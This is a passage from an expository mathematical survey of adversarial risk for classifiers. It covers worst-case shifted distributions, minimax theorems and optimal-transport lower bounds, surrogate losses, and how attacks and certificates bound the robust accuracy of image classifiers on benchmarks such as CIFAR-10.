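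### A risk that no distribution attains

Let every input be 0 with label 0, and let ε = 0.1. Suppose a predictor returns x′ if its input x′ lies in [0, 0.1), and 0 otherwise. Because the label is 0, its absolute loss at x′ equals its prediction.

The ball around 0 is the interval [−0.1, 0.1]. The loss there comes arbitrarily close to 0.1 but never equals it, so the adversarial risk is 0.1. An adversary who moves all the data to 0.09 causes a risk of 0.09, and moving them to 0.099 raises it to 0.099. But every distribution in the W∞ ball is supported on [−0.1, 0.1], where the loss is below 0.1 at every point, so the average loss is also below 0.1, even if the adversary moves inputs at random.

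As the adversary moves the data toward 0.1, the shifted distributions converge to the distribution with all its mass at 0.1, which is also in the W∞ ball. The risk approaches 0.1 but drops to 0 at the limit, because the loss jumps down there.

The problem remains if the inputs are instead spread uniformly between −1 and 1. For every input in [0, 0.2), a tenth of the data, the ball contains points just below 0.1, so the loss over the ball has a supremum of 0.1 that it never reaches. The adversarial risk is 0.0125, and every distribution in the W∞ ball has a lower natural risk. Densities make the three conventions agree, but they do not guarantee that a worst distribution exists.

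### When some distribution attains the risk

If the loss in the example were 0.1 at the point 0.1, the adversary could move all the data there and attain the risk. The loss would still jump, but it would take the higher value at the jump. A function L is upper semicontinuous if, whenever points xₙ converge to x, the limit superior of L(xₙ) is at most L(x). Equivalently, the set where L is at least t is closed for every t. The original loss is not upper semicontinuous, because the set where it is at least 0.05 is [0.05, 0.1), which is not closed.

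An upper semicontinuous loss has a worst point in every closed ball. If points xₙ in the ball have losses that approach the supremum, some subsequence converges to a point x* of the ball, and by upper semicontinuity the loss at x* is at least the supremum. Pydi and Jog use another part of the Bertsekas–Shreve theorem to choose these worst points measurably, which gives an attack map and a distribution P* that attains the risk. Meunier and colleagues rely on the same theorem when they observe that a fixed classifier always has a deterministic best attack.

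Upper semicontinuity of the loss is sufficient for attainment but not necessary. When the adversarial risk is finite, some distribution in the W∞ ball attains it if and only if almost every labelled input has a worst point in its ball. Suppose Q attains the risk, and take a coupling of P and Q that moves inputs by at most ε. The loss at the moved point never exceeds the worst-case loss at the original point, and both have the same finite mean, so they are equal with probability one. Almost every ball therefore contains a worst point. Conversely, if almost every ball contains one, the adversary can choose it measurably by the selection theorem, and the resulting distribution attains the risk.

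The 0-1 loss always passes this test because it takes only two values. Pydi and Jog's proof for Borel regions needs only a map that is optimal to within 1/2, since a 0-1 loss within 1/2 of the optimum must equal it. The same reasoning covers regression trees, whose loss takes finitely many values for each label. A worst point can be missing only where the loss gets arbitrarily close to its supremum without reaching it.

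In Euclidean space, the 0-1 loss is upper semicontinuous for both labels only if the classifier gives every input the same label. For label 0, the loss is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, so A must be closed. For label 1, the complement of A must be closed. Both sets are closed only if A is empty or the whole space. Meunier and colleagues avoid this restriction by using a continuous score and counting a score of exactly zero as an error for both labels. Both error sets then include the decision boundary and are closed.

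Raising a bounded loss at each point x to the limit of its suprema over shrinking balls around x makes it upper semicontinuous. In the example, this changes the loss at 0.1 from 0 to 0.1, and the adversarial risk stays at 0.1. In other cases the change raises the risk. For inputs with label 0, it turns the region (0, 1) into [0, 1], and the closed-ball risk becomes the closed-expansion risk. If the inputs with each label have a density, the adversarial risk stays the same, but the distribution that attains it for the modified loss may not attain it for the original.

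### Lebesgue measurable regions

Pydi and Jog's Theorem 5 extends the representation to decision regions that are only Lebesgue measurable, and states that some distribution attains the supremum. Like their existence theorem for such regions, it requires an assumption on the data distribution, such as that it has densities. They note that their proof, which uses the theory of capacities, does not produce an attack map.

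When the data distributions have densities, a single shifted distribution attains the risk. Let D be a countable set of points in A, arranged in a list, that come arbitrarily close to every point of A. If an input with label 0 is less than ε from A, it is also less than ε from some point of D, and the adversary moves it to the first such point on the list. This rule is a Borel map. The adversary can miss only inputs at distance exactly ε from A, which have probability zero. For inputs with label 1, the adversary does the same with the complement of A. The inputs moved into error go to only countably many points.

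### Maps, random kernels and couplings

An attack map cannot split a point mass, but a Markov kernel can. It assigns to each labelled input a probability distribution on its ball, from which the adversary draws the perturbed point. An adversary who uses couplings chooses any distribution in the W∞ ball directly. Every map is a kernel that makes no random choices, and every kernel produces a coupling, so Pydi and Jog order the largest risks as

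maps ≤ kernels ≤ couplings.

In Euclidean space, kernels and couplings describe the same attacks. For any coupling of Z and Z′, the conditional distribution of Z′ given Z is a kernel that produces that coupling.

Maps can produce fewer distributions than kernels, but both give the same supremum of the risk against a fixed predictor, because the nearly optimal attack T_δ is a map. Pydi and Jog's Theorem 4 states the equality of all the suprema only for upper semicontinuous losses, but the maps in their proof of Lemma 5.2 establish it for every Borel loss. If some coupling, even a randomized one, attains a finite risk, then almost every ball has a worst point, and an attack map attains the risk too.

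Splitting a point mass can help an adversary that must choose its attack before learning which classifier it will face. In an example from Meunier and colleagues, two labels are equally likely. All inputs with label −1 are at 0, inputs with label 1 are at −1 or 1 with equal probability, and ε = 1. One classifier predicts label 1 only above 1/2, and the other only below −1/2. Each has a natural risk of 1/4. If the adversary knows which classifier is in use, a map can make that classifier wrong on every input.

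An adversary who doesn't know which classifier the defender uses can still move all inputs with label 1 to 0, where both classifiers predict −1, which guarantees an error rate of 1/2. Moving all inputs with label −1 to 1 causes errors only for the classifier that predicts label 1 above 1/2, so a defender who anticipates the move uses the other classifier and keeps the error rate at 1/2. If the adversary instead moves half of these inputs to −1 and half to 1, either classifier has an error rate of 3/4.

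### Conditions and conclusions

The table assumes finitely many labels, and every row except the last uses closed balls. "Completed" means the expectation may require the completed distribution.

| Loss | Data | Does the risk exist? | Equal to the supremum over the W∞ ball? | Does some distribution attain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | any | yes | yes | yes |
| Upper semicontinuous | any | yes | yes | yes |
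| 0-1 loss, Borel region | any | yes, completed | yes | yes |
| Any Borel loss | any | yes, completed | yes | if finite, exactly when almost every ball contains a worst point |
| 0-1 loss, Lebesgue measurable region | densities | yes | yes | yes |
| 0-1 loss, Lebesgue measurable region | no densities | not always | only if the risk exists | not guaranteed |
| Any Borel loss, open balls | any | yes | only over W∞ distances below ε | not always, even if the loss is continuous |

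## The best classifier for two overlapping classes, and a shift that does not depend on the classifier

For a fixed classifier, the adversarial risk is the natural risk on shifted data, and the shift usually depends on the classifier. The smallest adversarial risk that any classifier can achieve is also a natural risk on shifted data, but here a single shift gives a lower bound for all classifiers. This smallest risk depends only on how much of the two classes lies within 2ε of each other.

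### Two orders of play

Let w₀ and w₁ be the probabilities of the two labels. A classifier picks a Borel region A, and an adversary picks a pair of distributions Q₀ and Q₁, each within W∞ distance ε of the corresponding class distribution P₀ or P₁. The resulting error is

r(A; Q₀, Q₁) = w₀·Q₀(A) + w₁·Q₁(Aᶜ).

If the classifier moves first, the adversary answers with the worst pair for A, and the error is the adversarial risk R(A; P, ε). The best first move therefore leads to the smallest adversarial risk,

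R* = inf over A of sup over (Q₀, Q₁) of r(A; Q₀, Q₁).

If the adversary moves first, the classifier can then be chosen to give each input its more probable label under the shifted distribution. This is the Bayes classifier. When the two labels are equally likely, its error is (1 − TV(Q₀, Q₁))/2, where the total variation distance TV(Q₀, Q₁) is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q₀ and Q₁ assign to the same set.

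A player who moves second knows more, so the adversary can never do better by moving first. Pydi and Jog prove in their Theorem 8 that in Euclidean space the adversary does equally well in either order, and that both players have an optimal choice. There are a region A* and a pair Q* = (Q₀*, Q₁*) such that, for every region A and every allowed pair Q,

r(A*; Q) ≤ r(A*; Q*) ≤ r(A; Q*).

The first inequality means that Q* is a worst shift for A*, and the second means that A* is a Bayes classifier for Q*. The middle term equals R*.

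Every classifier has an error of at least R* on Q*, but Q* need not be the worst shift for every classifier. For instance, in the earlier example with 100 coordinates, the half-flipped classifier and the all-ones classifier have different worst shifts.

The theorem also gives a way to check a guessed region and pair. The adversarial risk of any region is an upper bound on R*, and the Bayes error on any allowed pair is a lower bound. If the two bounds are equal, the region and the pair are both optimal.

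### Gaussians and point masses

Suppose the labels are equally likely and the classes are Gaussian on the line with means −1 and 1 and unit variance. Without an attack, the best classifier switches labels at 0 and has an error of Φ(−1), or 15.9%. With ε = 0.5, the adversary can move the means to −0.5 and 0.5. The Bayes error on the shifted classes is Φ(−0.5), or 30.9%, so no classifier has a lower adversarial risk. The threshold at 0 has this adversarial risk, so it is still the best classifier.

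| Budget ε | Class means after the shift | Smallest adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 and 1 | 15.9% |
| 0.25 | −0.75 and 0.75 | 22.7% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 30.9% |
| 0.75 | −0.25 and 0.25 | 40.1% |
| 1 or more | both 0 | 50% |

Once both means are at 0, the shifted classes are identical and a constant classifier is optimal.

The same check works in d dimensions for Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and independent coordinates of variance σ². Let the adversary move each coordinate of the two means towards 0 by ε, or all the way if |μᵢ| ≤ ε. The new means are m and −m, where

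mᵢ = sign(μᵢ)·max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0).

The Bayes error on the shifted classes is Φ(−‖m‖₂/σ). If m is not zero, the linear classifier with weights m has an adversarial risk equal to this error, because m·μ − ε‖m‖₁ = ‖m‖₂². No other classifier, linear or not, has a lower adversarial risk. In the example with 100 coordinates and means of ±0.2, the all-ones classifier is optimal at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.25, m is zero and the smallest adversarial risk is 50%.

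When one label is more common, an attack can move the best boundary. If label 0 has probability 3/4 in the one-dimensional example with means of ±1, the best threshold without an attack is (ln 3)/2 ≈ 0.55, with an error of 12.7%. At ε = 0.5, the best threshold is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, with an adversarial risk of 22.3%. The shift to means of ±0.5 is again optimal, but the shifted classes overlap more, so the threshold for predicting the rarer label is higher. As ε shrinks to zero, the best threshold returns to 0.55. Morris and Murray prove a more general result: under regularity conditions, the best regions converge to the Bayes classifier's region in Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from a point in either set to the other set.

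An adversary can also make classes that do not overlap indistinguishable. Suppose the two labels are equally likely, all inputs with label 0 are at 0, all inputs with label 1 are at 0.15, and ε = 0.1. A classifier can have zero natural risk, but the adversary can move both classes to 0.075. Any classifier must give that point a single label, so its adversarial risk is at least 1/2, and a constant classifier achieves 1/2.

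The smallest closed-ball risk in this example jumps from 0 to 1/2 when the budget reaches 0.075. The smallest open-ball risk is still 0 at that budget because the open balls around the two points are disjoint. García Trillos and colleagues use two such point masses to show that the two smallest risks can differ. They also prove that, for all but countably many budgets, the two smallest risks are equal and every best classifier for closed balls is also best for open balls.

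### The matching formula

The adversary's strategy for the point masses works for any two classes. The adversary matches inputs with label 0 to inputs with label 1. If the two inputs in a pair are at most 2ε apart, it moves both to their midpoint, which is within ε of each.

To make this precise for equally likely labels, let π be a coupling of P₀ and P₁. It now pairs inputs from different classes, whereas the couplings in the definition of W∞ paired original inputs with moved ones. Define

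D = the infimum, over all couplings π of P₀ and P₁, of π(‖x₀ − x₁‖ > 2ε).

This is the smallest share of mass that a matching must pair at a distance above 2ε. The smallest adversarial risk is then

R* = (1 − D)/2.

At ε = 0, D is the total variation distance and the formula gives the ordinary Bayes error. In 2019 Pydi and Jog proved the formula using a duality theorem from optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. They credit Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal with a similar result, published the same year in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*.

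One half of the proof follows from the midpoints. Suppose x₀ and x₁ are at most 2ε apart. If the midpoint lies in A, the adversary can cause an error on x₀, and otherwise on x₁. Every region therefore loses at least one input from each such pair. Averaging over the coupling gives

P₀(A⊕ε) + P₁(Aᶜ⊕ε) ≥ π(‖x₀ − x₁‖ ≤ 2ε),

and the best coupling gives R(A; P, ε) ≥ (1 − D)/2.

For the other half we need a region whose risk comes close to this bound. Strassen's theorem of 1965 states that

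D = sup over closed sets C of [ P₁(C) − P₀(C⊕2ε) ].

A set C with a large difference contains much of class 1 and has little of class 0 within 2ε of it. Choose a C that comes within δ of the supremum, and let the classifier give label 1 on A = C⊕ε. The adversary cannot move an input in C out of A, so it can cause errors on at most a share 1 − P₁(C) of class 1. It can move an input with label 0 into A only if the input lies in C⊕2ε. Hence

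R(A; P, ε) ≤ ( P₀(C⊕2ε) + 1 − P₁(C) )/2 ≤ (1 − D + δ)/2,

and letting δ shrink to zero proves the formula.

The midpoints also give the adversary an optimal pair of shifted distributions. Some coupling of the two classes attains D. If the adversary moves each pair of coupled points within 2ε of each other to their midpoint and leaves the other inputs alone, the two shifted classes share at least a fraction 1 − D of their mass. The Bayes error on them is therefore at least (1 − D)/2 = R*, so the adversary does just as well if it must choose its shift before the classifier is chosen.

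For the Gaussians with means ±1 and ε = 0.5, D is about 0.383. The midpoint strategy leaves that share of each class in place, so the pair of distributions it produces differs from the translated Gaussians. Both pairs are optimal under the 0-1 loss.

Pydi and Jog extend the formula to labels with unequal probabilities by generalising Strassen's theorem to distributions of unequal total mass. They first prove the finite case by linear programming duality, then approximate general distributions by finite ones and extract a limit of the optimal matchings. R* is the largest mass with label 0 that one can match to equal mass with label 1 within a distance of 2ε. If 80% of the inputs are at 0 with label 0, 20% are at 0.15 with label 1, and ε = 0.1, then R* is 0.2, which a classifier achieves by always predicting label 0.

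### Lower bounds on data sets

On a finite data set, the formula reduces to counting edges in a graph. Two inputs are joined by an edge if they have different labels and are at most 2ε apart. The largest number of edges that can be selected without using any input twice equals the smallest number of errors that any classifier can make on the data set under attack.

Suppose ε = 0.1, three inputs with label 0 are at 0, 0.3 and 0.8, and three inputs with label 1 are at 0.15, 0.25 and 1.2. The edges join 0 to 0.15, 0.3 to 0.15, and 0.3 to 0.25. Selecting the edge between 0.3 and 0.15 would rule out the other two edges, but selecting those two gives two disjoint pairs, so every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 2/6. A classifier can achieve this risk by labelling the balls around the other four inputs correctly, with errors only for the inputs at 0.3 and 0.15.

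In 2019 Pydi and Jog calculated the smallest possible adversarial risk for the original and augmented versions of four image data sets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). Some of the values were nonzero, so at those perturbation budgets no classifier can be completely accurate under attack, even on the training set.

These lower bounds hold for every learning algorithm and network architecture. The bound is zero whenever all oppositely labelled images in the data set are more than 2ε apart. A classifier can then be perfect on that data set by memorising a ball around each image, so a bound of zero is little evidence that a classifier can be robust on new images.

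Restricting the choice of classifier can raise the smallest risk above the matching bound. In the earlier example from Meunier and colleagues, an adversary who moves first can force an error of 3/4 on both of the defender's classifiers. The defender could not choose a constant classifier, whose error of 1/2 equals the matching bound.

### When a best classifier exists

There might be no region that attains the infimum. Without an attack, one can build the best region by comparing the probabilities of the two labels at each point. Under attack, this method fails because the loss at an input depends on the labels the classifier assigns throughout a ball around that input.

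Pydi and Jog obtain a best region from work by Peter Huber and Volker Strassen, who in 1973 studied statistical tests that remain reliable when the data distributions are uncertain. The key is an inequality for expansions. Expansion preserves unions, and the expansion of an intersection lies inside the intersection of the expansions. Therefore

R(A ∪ B; P, ε) + R(A ∩ B; P, ε) ≤ R(A; P, ε) + R(B; P, ε).

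This property is called submodularity, and it leads to a short existence proof. Define the excess of A as R(A; P, ε) − R*. Subtracting 2R* from both sides shows that the excess of a union is at most the sum of the excesses. Let A₁, A₂, … be Borel regions such that the excess of Aₙ is at most 2⁻ⁿ, and let U_N be the union of all Aₙ with n ≥ N. Applying the inequality to finite unions and then taking the limit shows that the excess of U_N is at most 2^(1−N).

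Let K be the intersection of all the U_N, which is the set of points in infinitely many of the Aₙ. Since K lies inside every U_N, P₀(K⊕ε) ≤ P₀(U_N⊕ε) for every N. The complements of the U_N increase to Kᶜ, so their expansions increase to Kᶜ⊕ε and the probabilities of these expansions converge to that of Kᶜ⊕ε. The excess of K is therefore zero.

K is a Borel set, and the proof requires only that the class distributions be completed. It also works for open balls. Together with the midpoint strategy, it gives the minimax theorem for Borel regions and arbitrary classes. Pydi and Jog state their Theorem 8 for Lebesgue measurable regions, whose risk may be undefined when the classes have no densities. Frank and Niles-Weed assume densities when they restate the theorem.

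Other existence proofs use different methods and assumptions:

| Work | Balls | Best region found among | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and colleagues | closed, any norm | universally measurable sets | at least one class has a density |
| Bungert and colleagues | open | Borel sets | technical conditions on the space and the data |
| García Trillos and colleagues | closed | Borel sets | bounded sets have compact closure |

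Awasthi and colleagues take a sequence of regions whose risks approach R* and show that, for some subsequence, the points that belong to infinitely many of its regions form a best region. They added a density assumption to this theorem in the corrected version. By the submodularity argument, the conclusion holds for Borel regions without that assumption, because every such sequence has a subsequence in which the nth region's risk exceeds R* by less than 2⁻ⁿ. Searching only among Borel sets also avoids the gap in their proof that expansions of universally measurable sets are universally measurable.

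No universally measurable region has lower risk than the best Borel region, because the midpoint argument applies to every region whose risk is defined.

There are often many best regions. For the point masses at 0 and 0.15 with ε = 0.05, a region has zero risk exactly when it contains the interval from 0.1 to 0.2 and misses the interval from −0.05 to 0.05. Submodularity implies that unions and intersections of best regions are also best. Bungert and colleagues use this to prove that there are a smallest and a largest best region, each unique in a suitable sense. In the example, the smallest is the interval from 0.1 to 0.2, and the largest is the complement of the interval from −0.05 to 0.05.

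Some best regions also have a simple shape. Awasthi and colleagues show that the adversarial risk never increases when we keep only the points of A that lie in some ε-ball contained in A. This removes isolated points, thin spikes and the vertical line that did not affect the natural risk. On the real line, some best region therefore consists only of intervals of length at least 2ε. For Euclidean balls, Bungert and colleagues prove that some best region has a smooth boundary, locally the graph of a differentiable function whose slope varies in a controlled way. This holds even for finite data sets, where the natural risk does not restrict the boundary between the data points.

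Finding a best region becomes a convex problem if the classifier can output a probability. Let u(x), between 0 and 1, be the probability of predicting label 1 at x. The adversarial risk of u is the average, over thresholds t between 0 and 1, of the adversarial risks of the regions where u exceeds t. So if u is optimal, almost every one of these regions is optimal too. Bungert and colleagues write the adversarial part of this convex objective as a total variation, which measures how much u changes within the balls. Researchers in image processing use similar objectives to remove noise while keeping sharp edges.

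### More than two classes

With two classes, then, a classifier gains nothing by answering with probabilities. García Trillos and colleagues note that this can fail with more classes, and five point masses in the plane provide an example with l-infinity balls. Let five equally likely classes be at

(0, 0), (9, 3), (16, 12), (8, 20) and (−2, 10),

with ε = 5. Each class is within 2ε = 10 of the classes before and after it in the list, counting the last as a neighbour of the first, and farther than 10 from the other two. The balls of neighbouring classes overlap, and no point lies in three balls.

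A classifier that gives each point one label protects a class only if it gives that class's label to every point in the class's ball. Neighbouring classes have overlapping balls, so they cannot both be protected. At most two of the five classes can therefore be protected, and the smallest adversarial risk for such a classifier is 3/5. A classifier that gives probability 1/2 to each of the two possible labels in every overlap has a risk of 1/2. The adversary can force a risk of at least 1/2 on any classifier by moving half of each class into each of its two overlaps, where any classifier is wrong at least half the time.

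Without randomisation, the order of play therefore matters. The adversary can force a risk of 3/5 by moving second but only 1/2 by moving first, because randomisation does not help the classifier against fixed data. García Trillos and colleagues restore the minimax theorem for any number of classes by allowing probabilistic answers. They prove that some probabilistic Borel classifier and some shifted distribution form a saddle point if bounded sets have compact closure.

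Their formula for the smallest risk generalises the matching of two classes. Weight each shifted class distribution by the probability of its label, and find the smallest measure λ that is at least as large as every one of these weighted distributions on every set. The adversary shifts the classes so as to make the total mass of λ as small as possible, and

smallest risk = 1 − total mass of λ.

The more the shifted classes overlap, the less mass λ needs. In the example, λ puts mass 1/10 on one point in each of the five overlaps, for a total of 1/2. García Trillos and colleagues also express this as a transport problem that groups mass from two or more classes that the adversary can bring together and leaves some mass ungrouped.

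### Surrogate losses

Minimising the 0-1 loss is computationally intractable in general, so training algorithms fit a score f by minimising a surrogate loss, which is φ(f(x)) for label 1 and φ(−f(x)) for label 0. The resulting classifier predicts label 1 where f is positive. Frank and Niles-Weed prove a minimax theorem for every φ that is nonnegative, non-increasing and lower semicontinuous (at any jump, φ takes the lower value) and tends to zero for large scores. The exponential loss φ(t) = e^(−t) meets these conditions.

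If an input has label 1 with probability η, the smallest expected surrogate loss there is

C(η) = inf over scores a of [ η·φ(a) + (1 − η)·φ(−a) ].

For any shifted distribution Q, let η_Q(x) be the probability of label 1 at x under Q. Frank and Niles-Weed's Theorem 6 states that

smallest adversarial surrogate risk = sup over Q of E_Q[ C(η_Q(X)) ],

where Q runs over the same W∞ ball as before. Some Q attains the supremum, and some Borel score attains the smallest risk if scores may be infinite. The 0-1 loss corresponds to C(η) = min(η, 1 − η).

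Their proof treats the two losses φ(f) and φ(−f) as separate functions h₁ and h₀, constrained only by η·h₁ + (1 − η)·h₀ ≥ C(η) for every η. This makes the problem convex, so a standard duality theorem applies. They then show that allowing more pairs of functions does not lower the minimum.

For the exponential loss, C(η) = 2√(η(1 − η)), and the best score is half the logarithm of η/(1 − η). In the earlier example of equally likely Gaussian classes with means ±1 and ε = 0.5, shifting the means to ±0.5 makes the best score x/2, with risk e^(−1/8) ≈ 0.88. The adversarial risk of x/2 on the original classes is also e^(−1/8), so both the score and the shift are optimal. Without an attack, the best score is x, which is twice as steep, and its risk is e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61.

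The translated classes are therefore optimal for both the exponential loss and the 0-1 loss. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that a single Q is optimal for all the surrogate losses they consider. The midpoint pair is not optimal for the exponential loss, because it leaves some inputs in place when moving them would raise the loss.

Frank and Niles-Weed prove in Theorem 7 that a score f* and a distribution Q* are both optimal if and only if Q* is a worst attack on f* and f* attains the smallest expected loss C(η) at almost every input under Q*. Every optimal Q* is therefore a worst attack on every optimal score. They suggest that this may explain transfer attacks, in which perturbations computed for one network also fool another, but the theorem applies only to optimal scores. How to compute an optimal Q* is an open problem.

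A low surrogate risk does not guarantee a low adversarial risk under the 0-1 loss. In the earlier example of point masses at 0 and 0.15 with ε = 0.1, both classes can move to 0.075, so the smallest exponential risk is C(1/2) = 1. Let fₙ be 1/n below 0.05 and −1/n from 0.05 upwards. The adversary can cause an error on every input, so the risk under the 0-1 loss is 1 for every n, twice the smallest possible value. Yet the exponential risk is e^(1/n), which converges to the minimum of 1 as n grows.

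Frank and Niles-Weed cite a 2022 result by Meunier and colleagues that a family of surrogate losses used in practice has this defect. Frank's 2025 paper on surrogate risk bounds studies settings without the defect, and bounds how fast the 0-1 risk approaches its minimum as the surrogate risk approaches its own.

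## Image classifiers and finite samples: what an attacked test set measures

Nobody can compute the adversarial risk of a large image classifier exactly. Researchers bound it from below with attacks, which search the ball around each test image for a misclassified point. They bound it from above with certificates, which prove that some of the balls contain no such point. Both bounds concern a finite test set, so extending them to the population of images requires a statistical argument.

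### The attacked test set as a shifted distribution

Let Pₙ be the distribution that gives weight 1/n to each of n labelled test images (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Its adversarial risk, which Liu and colleagues call the empirical adversarial risk, is an average of n worst-case losses:

R(f; Pₙ, ε) = (1/n) Σᵢ sup { ℓ(f(x′), yᵢ) : x′ in B(xᵢ, ε) }.

An attack replaces each image xᵢ by some point of B(xᵢ, ε) and keeps its label. The distribution Qₙ of the attacked images is in the W∞ ball around Pₙ, and the error rate on these images is the natural risk under Qₙ, so

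R(f; Qₙ) ≤ R(f; Pₙ, ε).

Under the 0-1 loss, the error under attack is a lower bound on the adversarial risk R(f; Pₙ, ε), and the two are equal only if the attack finds a misclassified point in every ball that contains one. Papers usually report accuracy instead of error, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, 1 − R(f; Pₙ, ε). Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so evaluations count only the part of each ball that consists of valid images.

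### How attacks choose their points

Against a linear classifier, the worst perturbation moves every coordinate by ε in a direction that depends on the sign of its weight. The one-step sign method applies the same rule to a network, with the gradient of the loss L in place of the weights:

T(x, y) = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The gradient describes the loss only near x, and the worst point may lie elsewhere in the ball. Suppose moving a one-dimensional input by δ changes its margin to 0.3 − 20δ + 250δ², and ε = 0.1. The margin falls at first as δ grows, so the sign method moves the input by the full 0.1, where the margin is 0.8 and the prediction is still right. But at δ = 0.04 the margin is −0.1, so the classifier is wrong.

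The iterated form, which Mądry and colleagues used for adversarial training, takes many smaller steps. It recomputes the gradient after each step and clips any coordinate that has left the cube. With steps of 0.02, it reaches δ = 0.04 after two steps and finds the error. It can still get stuck at a local maximum of the loss, so evaluators often repeat it from random starting points.

AutoAttack, the standard ensemble, runs four attacks. Two are iterated gradient attacks, one looks for a nearby point across the decision boundary, and one, Square, searches at random without gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network withstands all four. The ensemble is itself an attack map, since it can send each image to the first misclassified point that any member finds. The network's error rate under the ensemble is therefore at least as high as under any single member.

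Measured accuracy can differ greatly between attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tests a face classifier trained with a privacy defence, at ε = 0.031. Its accuracy is 88.8% under Square and 16.9% under the boundary attack, but 0% under the ensemble, because every image it classifies correctly under one attack is misclassified under another. A network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) has 51.31% accuracy under a 50-step iterated attack and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Another network in the same paper, trained against only the one-step method with a budget of 12/255, has 80.23% accuracy on unperturbed images and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

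### Defences that looked stronger than they were

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring pattern of defences that work against known attacks until stronger or better-tuned ones weaken them. One example is k-Winners-Take-All (2020), which keeps only the k largest activations in a layer and sets the others to zero. This makes the network's output jump at very many inputs, and its gradient is a poor guide to the loss even a short distance away.

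On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, this network has an accuracy of 18.50% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy falls to 7.40% when evaluators add 30 restarts of Square. The network and the budget are the same in both evaluations, but the stronger attack finds a distribution in the W∞ ball on which the network makes more errors.

Newer defences have had the same problem on a smaller scale. MeanSparse (2024) adds an operator to an adversarially trained network, which then scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack that replaces the operator's gradient with a more useful approximation lowers the score to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still ranks the network first because it uses the uncorrected figure.

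### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no point of B(x, ε) changes the prediction at x. Brau and colleagues stress that it establishes stability and not correctness: if the prediction is wrong, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts the test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof exists. The worst-case 0-1 loss at each of these images is 0, so

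attacked error ≤ R(f; Pₙ, ε) ≤ 1 − certified accuracy.

The certificates that require the least computation use a Lipschitz constant. Suppose a perturbation within ε can change each class score by at most Lε. It can then narrow the gap between two scores by at most 2Lε, so the prediction cannot change if the gap between the two highest scores is larger than that. At ε = 8/255, a gap of 0.3 is enough if L = 4 (2Lε ≈ 0.25) but not if L = 5 (2Lε ≈ 0.31). Designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks usually build every layer so that it cannot increase distances, which keeps L at 1 or below.

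Another method, interval bound propagation, computes an interval for each unit of the network that contains every value the unit can take. It loses precision because it ignores how the units depend on each other. In the earlier two-unit network for |x − 0.5|, each unit lies between 0 and 0.1 when x is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the method bounds the output by 0.2, although the true maximum is 0.1. A classifier that changes its label when the output exceeds 0.15 is therefore robust at x = 0.5 with ε = 0.1, but the method cannot prove this.

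Splitting the interval at 0.5 solves the problem, because on each half one of the units is zero and the bound becomes 0.1. Complete verifiers keep splitting until they have a proof or a counterexample. The number of cases can grow exponentially, and Brau and colleagues note that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) explains that adversarial training minimises the loss at points that an attack finds, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training with interval bounds minimises an upper bound. Many recent methods minimise a weighted average of the two, which is not a bound in either direction. Proofs of robustness then come from a verifier run after training.

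### The current figures on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images in ten classes. The usual budget is ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 steps on its scale from 0 to 255. As of April 2026, the highest attacked accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard was 73.71%, achieved by a 2024 network trained with 300 million synthetic images. The network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04%, and an ordinarily trained one has 0%. Bunzel counted 98 robust models on the leaderboard in July 2026, none of them later than 2024, so it may not include the strongest networks of the past two years. The 98 models had a mean accuracy of 87.49% on unperturbed images, about 7.6 points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture.

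Certified accuracy is much lower. In a June 2026 comparison by Melis and colleagues, SortNet, a Lipschitz-bounded network, has the highest, at 40.39%. Their own network has the highest among ReLU networks, at 35.84%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also treats Lipschitz-based methods as the state of the art for certificates at this budget.

| Network | Unperturbed accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
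|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench leader | 93.68% | 73.71% | none listed |
| SortNet | 54.84% | none listed | 40.39% |
| Melis and colleagues, certified training | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Melis and colleagues, adversarial training | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |

The figures 73.71% and 40.39% belong to different networks, so the 33-point difference between them is not an uncertainty about either one. For the network with certified training, the adversarial risk on the test set lies between 63.31% and 64.16%, which leaves 85 images undecided. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists gaps of 0.1 to 0.4 points between such bounds for three other certified training methods.

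For the adversarially trained network, the lower bound on the risk is 58.01% and the upper bound is close to 100%. The upper bound is a rough estimate because Melis and colleagues tried only ten images, and the verifier proved none of them robust within its 1,000-second limit. Better verification could raise the certified accuracy to at most 41.99%. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) also uses accuracy under attack as an upper bound on certified accuracy.

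The true robust accuracy of the leaderboard's best network could be anywhere up to 73.71%. An image that survives every attack but has no certificate may have an adversarial example that the attacks didn't find, or it may be robust without the verifier having proved it. Some evidence suggests that the attacks miss few vulnerable images on networks with standard components. For eleven such entries on RobustBench, adding another attack lowers the measured accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points. But the attacks use similar search methods, so they may miss the same adversarial examples.

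### From the test set to the population

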